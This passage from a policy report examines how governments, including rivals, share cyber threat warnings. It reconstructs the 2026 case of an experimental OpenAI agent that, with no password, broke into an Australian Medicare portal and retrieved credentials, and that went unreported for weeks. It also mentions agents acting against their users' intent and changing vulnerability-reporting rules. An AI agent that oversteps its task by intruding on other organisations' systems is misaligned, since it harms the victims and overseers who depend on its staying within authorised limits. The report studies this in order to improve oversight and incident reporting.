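Changing servers and files used to take human effort, so attackers often reused them. An AI agent can rewrite a malicious program for each victim, which gives every copy a different hash, and can rent or hijack a new server whenever it loses one. Networks of hijacked routers already give attackers a large supply of addresses. Even if a country receives a complete and accurate list of hashes from one day's attacks, none of them may match the files used the next day.

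An expired indicator is still useful for investigating past attacks. The hospital in Porto could find the earlier contact in its records even if the server had since gone offline, and several countries can work out how far an attack spread by searching for the same address. Teams should mark old indicators as expired and keep them.

Descriptions of attackers' behaviour stay useful for longer than lists of their files and servers. CISA found that attackers with AI frameworks still use familiar techniques, so a warning about deleted backups would probably still apply after every file and server had changed. But such a warning is harder to automate, because administrators also delete backups for ordinary reasons and a firewall cannot distinguish the two cases. Analysts have to adapt the warning to each network and accept some false alarms.

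Information about a vulnerability is useful until the flaw is patched, but defenders now have less time to act on it. The Cross-Border Data Forum's 2026 article *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows* cites figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The average time between a vulnerability's discovery and its confirmed use by an attacker fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23.2 days in 2025, and a working attack now appears after about 20 hours. The last figure may not be comparable with the others, since a working attack can exist before anyone uses it on a victim, but the drop is so large that the time available has almost certainly shortened.

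### Sources and unpatched flaws

A team may know the address of an attacker's server because an intelligence service has broken into the attacker's systems. If firewalls in a dozen countries block that address on the same morning, the attacker will wonder how the defenders knew, and may find the intrusion and shut it out. The service would then lose its view of the attacker's later operations. Sharing even an ordinary indicator can reveal which networks a government monitors and how quickly it notices an intruder.

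Vulnerabilities are riskier to share. A flaw in a widely used firewall exposes ministries in Washington, Beijing and Berlin, and anyone who knows about it before it is patched can use it against the others. The usual solution is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker privately and publishes the details once a fix is ready. Governments don't always do this. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw its agencies have found or keep it secret for intelligence work. A rival that receives a US warning about one flaw may therefore reasonably suspect that the United States is withholding others.

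China's rules make foreign teams even more cautious. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The ministry shares the reports with the national incident response team and the Ministry of Public Security. Fixes often take weeks, so Chinese authorities learn of many flaws before they are fixed. A foreign team that privately alerts a maker subject to the rules can expect the ministry to know within two days.

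The same rules limit what people in China can share abroad. Those who find an unpublished flaw may not give the details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who discovers a flaw in German hospital software may tell the company that wrote it, but not the German national team. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months over the company's handling of a severe flaw in Log4j, software used across the internet. The company had told the American foundation that maintains Log4j but had not promptly told the ministry.

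Microsoft suggested in 2022 that China's rules on reporting software flaws had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but it does not show that any particular flaw went from the ministry to an attacker. The rules also have a defensive purpose, since a government that learns of flaws early can protect its own networks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives makers even less time, 24 hours, to send the authorities a first warning, but the only vulnerabilities they must report are those attackers are already exploiting. The authorities therefore have far fewer secret flaws to protect, and rival governments have less reason to suspect them of collecting flaws to use in attacks.

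### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, were testing unreleased models when each group discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. No quick patch could fix them. The companies explained in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

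The public received advice on what to do. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites and sign software. The guidance included no claim that anyone had broken or weakened those methods. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster move.

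A foreign government can follow this advice without seeing the mathematics, but it cannot judge for itself how urgent the move is or which of its systems to change first. In their statement, the companies name only the US government as a recipient of their report. An official in Brasília or Beijing might suspect that Washington is using the findings to read other countries' messages while it protects its own. The secrecy may not last long because, as the companies noted, "American labs are not the only research labs."

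Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. Its July 2026 paper, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In the days before the December warning, the company also published theoretical results on lattice cryptography, the family of methods to which HAWK belongs, after showing them to the US government and outside cryptographers. It makes sense to withhold details only when an attacker could use them against systems that people still rely on. Secrecy about the December findings is therefore defensible, but it becomes harder to justify as those systems are replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, while the US government has given its agencies until 2035.

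### Privacy, liability and company secrets

Evidence of an attack often contains personal data. Usernames, file names, internet addresses and the email addresses used in a phishing campaign can identify someone, so privacy laws may limit where a team can send them. Data localisation laws, which require certain data to stay in the country, can limit this further. The Cross-Border Data Forum gives the example of an attacker who tricks an employee in the EU and then moves into the same company's American systems. These laws may prevent the company's defenders from following the compromised account between the two.

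The article calls for an explicit exception for security data, and for regulators to weigh the benefits of a transfer as well as its risks. These changes would apply to sharing with friendly countries but "presumably not with adversary countries", so they would not help two rival governments. Rivals could still exchange a good deal, because the hash of a malicious file seldom identifies anyone and a server's address is usually less revealing than a list of its victims. Privacy law will cause the most trouble for sharing agent logs.

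Companies also worry about being sued or fined for what they share. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk and lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the federal government and each other. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the law's protections, including limits on liability and an exemption from Freedom of Information Act requests, which could otherwise make the material public.

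The Act has become unreliable. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, and two further extensions have carried it to 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives had put a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it includes provisions against what he regards as past threats to free speech by the agency CISA. The administration wants an extension with no other changes.

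Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) notes that sharing continued through the autumn of 2025 after the law lapsed, although companies had to reassess their legal risks. A lapse would affect other countries indirectly, since the law covers what companies share with each other and with the US government. If a company withholds evidence on its lawyers' advice, American officials cannot use that evidence to warn a country such as Brazil.

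Companies hold back some information for commercial or security reasons rather than legal ones. A victim may not want customers to learn how easily the intruder got in, and a cloud provider may not want to reveal who its clients are. An AI developer may withhold details of how an attacker got round its safeguards, because those details could help other attackers do the same.

### Sharing part of a secret

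Intelligence agencies have long used tearlines to share the useful part of a secret report. The full report gives the facts and explains how the agency learned them. Below a marked line, the agency restates what a wider audience needs without revealing the source, so that it can detach this part and share it at a lower classification. In the hospital case, a secret report might explain that an agent inside the criminal group had supplied four server addresses. The tearline would contain the addresses and advice to hospitals to block them until Friday.

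A tearline works best when the recipient can act on it safely even if it is wrong. A hospital can block four unfamiliar addresses for a few days with little harm, but no government should accuse another state on the strength of an unexplained sentence, because a mistake could do great damage. A tearline can also point criminals to an informant, for example if only three people knew the four addresses. An attacker who suspects a leak can give each associate a different address and wait to see which one the firewalls block. Whoever writes the tearline can make this harder by delaying its release or by including only addresses that an ordinary victim could also have found.

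Like a tearline, the NSA's guidance on encryption gives operators instructions without the findings behind them. Sharing this way is easier between allies, who may later see the full report. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that government AI safety institutes use existing frameworks for exchanging classified material to tell each other about early signs of dangerous capabilities in AI models. The receiving institute would have to show that it could protect the information. Rivals rarely have such a framework, so they will have to rely on extracts that would do little harm if leaked.

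Governments can also reduce the risk of sharing vulnerabilities by choosing when to share them. A government can tell the product's maker first, wait for the patch, and then send it to every national team at the same time. If attackers are already using the flaw, it can advise everyone to switch off the affected feature without explaining exactly why. Skilled attackers may work out the flaw from the advice, but they will have less time to use it.

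Two teams can also use a cryptographic method called private set intersection to find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. If they find a match, they are probably investigating the same attack and can decide how much more to share. Exchanging hashes of internet addresses would not keep the other entries secret. IPv4, the older type of address still in wide use, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and look up which address produced each hash.

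### Whether sharing speeds up defence

The argument for sharing is strong, but measurements of its effect are scarce. The Cross-Border Data Forum article cites a 2024 model in which halving the number of sensors, the points from which defenders observe attacks, more than doubled the average time to detect an attack. This supports the idea that a country with only its own data will detect attacks more slowly. But the result is calculated from assumptions, and an executive of CrowdStrike, a security company with a commercial interest in moving data across borders, helped write the paper. The model also does not cover what happens after detection, when teams have to check and label what they send.

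Studies of real threat data show that defenders don't all see the same things. In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators that two commercial providers sold to their customers. Even for attacker groups that both companies tracked, only a few percent of the indicators overlapped. Pooling them would give defenders a much fuller list, but it may not stop more attacks, because some indicators will be out of date or irrelevant to a particular network.

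The closest thing to a large trial began in 2020, when more than 4,000 volunteers formed a coalition to share information about attacks that exploited the pandemic. *Helping hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) found that most of what the coalition published came from existing industry sources, and that its automatic quality checks kept out many of the volunteers' own finds. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58 percent of the malicious domains on the coalition's list when they were added, but only about a quarter of those related to the pandemic. Sharing added most where the threat was new and specific, which is encouraging for defence against AI-enabled attacks. The study measured what defenders could have known earlier, but not how many intrusions they prevented.

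The more than 20 leaders and specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among measures for AI security and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Their ranking is informed opinion and concerns AI laboratories, industry and government. The public evidence on exchanges between national teams consists mostly of individual cases, and there is even less on exchanges between rivals.

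National teams could improve on this with fairly little effort. STIX records have timestamps, so a team could compare when an address was first detected in one country with when it was first blocked in another, and note whether the attacker was still using it. They could publish the average delay each year without naming victims. If most warnings arrived after the attacker had moved on, the teams would know to spend less effort on lists of addresses and more on describing attackers' behaviour and getting patches out.

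## When an AI company is the first to know

Incident response teams can only share evidence they have received. When an attack runs on a commercial AI model, an engineer at the model's developer may be the first person able to recognise it. The developer's logs can show every organisation the attack targeted. If it hit one organisation in each of twenty countries, each government may have only one victim to examine, while the developer can see all twenty.

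AI developers can't see how their models are being used when other people run copies of them, and logs don't help if nobody reads them. Developers have the clearest view of an attack when the attacking agents are their own. By early October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The company was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for possible cases.

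Two governments can't use a hotline to pass on a warning that neither has received. Suppose an American developer's agent breaks into a health ministry in a rival country. The ministry traces the commands to American servers and asks Washington for an explanation. If the company hasn't told American officials, they would truthfully say they knew nothing about it, and the ministry would probably think they were lying. In 2026 an OpenAI agent did break into a government health website in Australia, and the company kept the news to itself for weeks. Because Australia is a close ally of the United States, the damage was mostly to OpenAI's reputation.

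### The Medicare breach by date

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use only, without all the safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

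The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about the national health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. There, without a private account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

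Much of what followed is known from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published on 1 December, reconstructs the sequence from them. The dates below are in Australian time. Most public accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

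| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
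| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew about the breach. OpenAI found it only because the break-in at Hugging Face in July had prompted a review of billions of earlier test and training runs. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. In Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, a security researcher names slow detection on both sides as the main lesson.

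Better monitoring might have shortened this period, but a reporting deadline would not have, because a company cannot report what it has not seen. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff, as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. An outside evaluator could check that claim by staging a similar intrusion.

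OpenAI knew about the breach for the next 29 days but did not tell Australia. The company said it had wanted to investigate and give a full account, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. If a deadline had required OpenAI to send a warning within 24 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have received it four weeks earlier.

The Australian government was largely responsible for the last 14 days. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and a weekend passed before staff began to check whether the flaw was real. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,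 earlier that month, yet the government learned of the breach by email.

Some of this delay is understandable. Researchers use that inbox to report possible weaknesses, and OpenAI said its message was about a "security vulnerability". But a model had already used the weakness, so the email was a report of an intrusion. An address that staff watch around the clock, and a rule that any report of actual access goes straight to the national cyber security centre, would have saved several days.

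### Two accounts of what the agent accessed

At a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had read public and non-public files and had written files to an internal server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The government had no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or the rest of the agency's network. The portal is separate from the systems that handle Medicare claims and payments (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). A journalist asked whether a state might be behind the intrusion, a question any government would face after such a discovery.

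OpenAI's account changed. In the email of 10 September, its security team wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The team had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026), a spokesperson mentioned only health statistics and internal file names on the day of the announcement. Four days later, OpenAI acknowledged in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that the model had run commands and retrieved internal files and credentials.

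The two sides agree that the agent did not take anyone's medical records. The important change concerns the credentials. Stolen credentials may let an intruder into other systems, so a victim should replace them at once, but anyone at Services Australia who relied on the email would have seen no need to. OpenAI made this error after spending 29 days establishing the facts.

The government also had to revise its first impression. Marles told reporters on 24 September that the agents' contacts with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal", but OpenAI later gave a less reassuring account of two of them. Its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and a crime statistics service in New South Wales had returned configuration data and operating logs.

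Albanese criticised the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He set up a taskforce, led by his department, to review whether existing procedures suit cyber incidents involving AI. The government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee, and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. It is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force. A company that knows first also has some control over when the public finds out, and the tabled messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

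### What developers owe foreign governments

AI developers have no general legal duty to warn a foreign government that their models have broken into systems in its country. Most rules on reporting cyber incidents apply to the organisation that suffers the attack. California's SB 53 applies to developers, but they report to the state.

The EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An American company that sells such a model in Europe therefore already has to report to a foreign authority. But the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. If the agent had broken into a statistics portal in Lisbon instead, the breach would probably have fallen outside the reporting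 duty on both grounds.

States may have their own duty to warn. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters, because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Governments disagree about whether international law imposes a similar duty for cyber attacks launched from their territory. Even if it does, the duty depends on what the government knows, and a government has no information to pass on if the company has not told it about the attack.

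Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a law to close that gap domestically. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. It might argue, for example, that the model cannot help an amateur carry out a serious cyber attack. Any event that weakens a claim in the document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model and the company's records, and then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega modelled the scheme on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

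This definition of an incident has an advantage over thresholds based on harm because it can cover cases that do no damage. If a developer has claimed that its agents cannot get past other organisations' access controls, a single case of an agent doing so is reportable. The Medicare breach would easily have met this definition.

As written, though, the scheme covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered the Medicare agent, which was internal. Ortega acknowledges that developers could in principle also write such cases for internal models, and the incidents of 2026 are a strong reason to require it. The reports would also go to only one country's agency, so a foreign victim would depend on that agency to pass the warning on.

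### Three routes for a warning

The developer can write directly to the victim, as OpenAI did. This is potentially the fastest route, since the people who run the server can start to repair it as soon as they read the message. No law generally requires developers to do this. The warning does little political damage at first because it looks like an ordinary report of a software flaw, but this resemblance makes its importance easy to miss. The victim may also be a small company that never tells its government. If ministers find out late, the political damage grows, as it did in Canberra.

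Alternatively, the developer can tell its own government, which then tells the other government. Officials can use an authenticated line and reach someone with authority at night. They can also say what their government knows about the cause, which a company cannot do. But each office that handles the warning can add delay, particularly if someone classifies it. Laws such as SB 53 partly cover the developer's report to its own government for some incidents, but nothing reliably compels that government to warn the other.

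This route is also politically the riskiest. The home government has to report a company's mistake as though it were partly responsible, and the recipient may suspect that the state was behind the attack. There is also a conflict of interest. If the warning describes a way into a rival government's server, the home government's intelligence agencies have a reason to withhold the warning and use the flaw first.

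The third option is for the developer to send both governments the same short message at the same time, with a copy to the victim. The recipients abroad would include the national incident response team, so that the warning would not depend on a single agency. The victim can start repairs immediately, and neither government can quietly withhold the warning. Kwon drew a similar lesson at the hearing when he spoke of making sure that "multiple members and aspects of government are informed".

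No general law requires a company to warn its own government and other affected governments at the same time, and it may need legal clearance before it sends technical details to a rival state. If it did warn them all at once, its own government would lose control over when other states found out, and might resent a private firm doing something close to diplomacy. But officials would already know about the incident if a foreign minister asked them about it.

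When a company's own agents have caused the incident, the best default is to warn the affected governments at the same time. The company can supply the technical facts, and the governments can then discuss intent. If the developer instead suspects that a foreign state is using its model to attack others, it should warn the victims, their governments and its own, and leave any approach to the suspected state to those governments. If Anthropic had told Beijing about GTG-1002 as soon as it detected the campaign, it might have alerted the operators.

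### Short deadlines and staged reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, so the dispute is mainly about how soon companies should have to report and what their reports should contain. Companies have reasonable arguments against a very short deadline.

A company may delay warning a government because it wants to avoid false alarms. If an automated check wrongly flagged one run in a million, it would produce a thousand false warnings for every billion runs. Checking them would take the recipients time. Services Australia took from a Friday afternoon to the following Tuesday to confirm a flaw that was real. Companies also fear liability. An early admission can become evidence in court, and Australia was considering a police referral within two weeks of OpenAI's email. The reason OpenAI gave was that its facts were incomplete.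 A company that reports too hastily may name the wrong system or blame the wrong model, and a government may act on the mistake before a correction arrives.

The EU's NIS2 Directive, which sets cyber security rules for important sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, requires organisations to report significant incidents in stages. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, an organisation must send an early warning, which need only indicate whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must add a first assessment of the severity and any indicators of compromise. A month after that second notification, it must send a final report on the cause and the remedies, or a progress report if the incident is still going on.

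NIS2 would not have applied to the Medicare breach even if it had happened in Europe, because it requires organisations to report incidents that affect their own services. But its timetable could easily be adapted for developers. Under that timetable, OpenAI would have told Services Australia by 13 August that one of its models appeared to have entered the statistics portal, apparently without malicious intent, and given a contact. By 15 August it would have sent the relevant addresses, the times of access and a provisional list of files. The final report would have been due on 15 September. OpenAI's only notice, sent on 10 September, would have met only the last of these deadlines.

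Reporting in stages makes incomplete facts less of a problem, because the recipient expects corrections. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". Waiting a month did not prevent the mistake about credentials, which supports his point. With an early warning, Services Australia could have searched its own logs in August and perhaps found the mistake on its own.

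Early warnings need a threshold as well as a timetable, to limit false alarms. A developer could send the warning once a person has checked the logs and has good reason to believe that a model gained non-public access to someone else's system. OpenAI already uses a similar threshold. It judged that the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because the access seemed consistent with what the public could see. Developers could report failed attempts to get past access controls, such as those at the institute, in a periodic summary.

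Liability is harder. Under NIS2, the "mere act of notification" does not increase an organisation's liability, but the organisation can still be liable for the incident itself. A law for developers could go further and bar regulators from using the early warning as evidence, but let them act on what they find independently. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then escape the consequences of a careless test by reporting it promptly.

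When an incident affects two or more member states, NIS2 also requires the authority that receives the report to inform the other affected states without undue delay. The EU can require this because its members share a legal system. Two rival governments would need a separate agreement to do the same, or would have to rely on the developer to notify both.

The NIS2 deadlines, like Ortega's 24-hour period, start only when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. A developer that reviews its test logs every three months could meet every deadline and still warn a victim three months late. It might even have a reason to review them less often, because it only has to report the incidents it finds. A deadline for developers should therefore come with a duty to monitor agents that can reach the internet, keep their logs, and review any unexplained access to outside systems within a fixed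 period, such as a week. Under this rule, the Australian government could have heard about the breach before the end of June.

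## Nuclear hotlines and notification centres

A government that knows about an attack affecting a rival needs a reliable way to tell the rival. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up two links for such messages. The 1963 hotline connected their leaders in emergencies. From 1988, two permanently staffed offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, exchanged routine notices about missiles and other weapons. Proposals for a similar link for cyber attacks or AI often draw on both the hotline and the centers, although the two worked very differently.

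### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US and Soviet governments communicated largely through their embassies, and the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a commercial telegraph company. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts how the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave his telegrams to a messenger and could only pray that the messenger would not stop to chat on the way. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a settlement in a long letter that took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in full. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Moscow broadcast a second message with harder terms.

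The American and Soviet governments had both suggested a direct link earlier in 1962, but they agreed on one only after the Cuban missile crisis. In December, American officials proposed keeping it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy, and saw no need to list all such situations in advance. A threshold this loose can work when only heads of government use the line, because they can judge what is urgent, but duty officers need a more exact one.

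The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), signed in Geneva on 20 June, sets out the technical details of the link. The main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' own messages and served as a backup. Each government had to keep its part of the link working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

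The Moscow-Washington hotline carried text because planners feared that a telephone could make a crisis worse. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, list the dangers as hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, awkward wording and mistranslation. With a teleprinter, a leader could consult advisers before answering. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, so each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet.

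The two governments encrypted their messages using paper tapes punched with random characters. The sending machine combined each character of the message with the next one on the tape, and the receiving machine reversed the process with an identical tape. If a tape is truly random, stays secret and is never used twice, an eavesdropper can learn nothing from the coded text except its length. Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send and gave copies to the other's embassy to take home. A message that decoded into readable text had to come from someone with the matching tape. Neither government had to reveal its own secret ciphers to use this system.

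The link opened on 30 August 1963. Operators tested it every hour, often with passages from literature. Each test confirmed that the machines worked, the tapes matched and someone was on duty at the other end.

### How the leaders used it in 1967

For almost four years, the only other traffic was an exchange of New Year greetings, according to *The Liberty Incident*, a website about an attack on an American ship. On 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Johnson what the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* calls the first substantive message. When the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, learned that the American terminal was in the Pentagon, he had the line extended to the White House.

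The leaders exchanged 19 messages in six days, by Simon and Simon's count, and the Americans also used the link to resend a telegram between foreign ministers. The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and said American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers could have mistaken the flights for American entry into the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had.

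A complaint on 6 June had a more mixed result. Johnson objected to Soviet press reports that American aircraft were taking part in the fighting, and pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Moscow checked with Soviet ships, which confirmed Johnson's account, and the Soviet press dropped the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the check had found, so American diplomats kept rebutting an accusation that Moscow had stopped making.

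By 10 June Israeli troops were advancing in Syria, a Soviet ally. Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would act, with military force if necessary, unless the United States made Israel honour the ceasefire. The U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times of that morning's messages, shown here in Washington time.

| Step | First exchange | Second exchange | Third exchange |
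|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow sends a message | 8:48 | 9:44 | 11:31 |
| Washington receives it | 8:52 | 9:52 | 11:34 |
| A translator makes a quick version | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:40 |
| Johnson receives it | 9:05 | 10:05 | 11:43 |
| Johnson approves a reply | 9:30 | 10:50 | 11:54 |
| Washington sends the reply | 9:39 | 10:58 | 11:58 |

Transmission took three to eight minutes, and Johnson had a translation within 21 minutes. He then spent 11 to 45 minutes on each answer. His replies contained no threats and assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop fighting. Johnson also moved American warships closer to Syria, where Soviet ships would notice them. The fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon mostly credit the calm American reaction, and observe that Kosygin's ultimatum, sent over the hotline, had made a clash more likely.

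The hotline was a poor tool for negotiating because diplomats could not keep up with it. On 6 June, a reply from Johnson reached Moscow 43 minutes after the American and Soviet ambassadors to the United Nations had begun the meeting where it might have helped. That night, Kosygin used the link to say he accepted a ceasefire text that his ambassador had already accepted in New York.

### The 1971 agreements

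On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that had grown out of their talks on limiting nuclear weapons. A history published by the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy group, traces both agreements to special working groups under those talks.

Careless digging or an enemy attack could cut the hotline's cable across northern Europe. The *Annex to the Agreement* added two satellite circuits, one through the international Intelsat system and the other through the Soviet Molniya II system. Each country could also have several terminals, with only one connected at a time, so that losing one building would not cut off its leader. The old circuits stayed in use until both sides were satisfied with the new ones.

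The other, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, requires each government to notify its counterpart immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. It must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it finds signs of interference with those systems or their communications, where this could create such a risk. Each must also give advance notice of missile launches beyond its own territory towards the other country. The parties are to use the hotline first for urgent messages.

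Like the health regulations, these rules call for a warning before anyone knows who is responsible. They also cover some cyber attacks, though the drafters were probably thinking of jamming. An intrusion into an American missile-warning network would count as a sign of interference, whether the intruder was a spy, a criminal or an AI agent. Ruhl proposed in 2024 that the United States and China sign a similar agreement on AI incidents, possibly with advance notice of large training runs and new military systems.

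### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five incoming American missiles, and Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack. That year a group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that the two countries work together to prevent such crises. The group wanted centres that would watch for dangerous incidents around the clock, exchange information during incidents of nuclear terrorism and discuss each side's nuclear forces and doctrine.

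The governments agreed on something narrower. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The treaty and its protocols appear in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987), from the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. The bureau states in its commentary that the Centers do not replace the hotline and have no role in managing crises. The Centers opened on 1 April 1988, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry.

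Most messages follow a fixed format. Under a 1988 agreement described by Russian Life (2009), a government planning to launch a long-range ballistic missile must send the date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires 14 days' notice of one large exercise a year. Staff can send these notices without asking a minister because their governments approved the contents when they negotiated the format. The officer who receives a notice knows where to find the impact area and which agencies need it, and can easily spot a missing field.

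Either side can send a message outside these formats as a gesture of goodwill. Such messages are rare, so the staff on duty would immediately know that something unusual had happened. The operators also have a separate text channel for technical coordination, which keeps discussion of problems such as a faulty terminal out of the official messages.

Operators handle enough messages to stay in practice. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. It now serves more than 50 other partners, under agreements that also cover conventional and chemical weapons and, since 2013, cyber incidents. Figures its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov add up to roughly 5,000 messages in 2022, down from about 6,300 in 2017. Operators in Washington and Moscow also test their line every two hours, or more than 4,000 times a year.

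Negotiations take place outside the Centers, whose representatives meet at least once a year to discuss equipment and procedures. This separation has helped the link survive bad relations, since neither government makes a political concession by answering a test message. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States sent Russia 1,182 notifications under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. Both figures were higher than in 2021.

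### The US–Russian link in 2026

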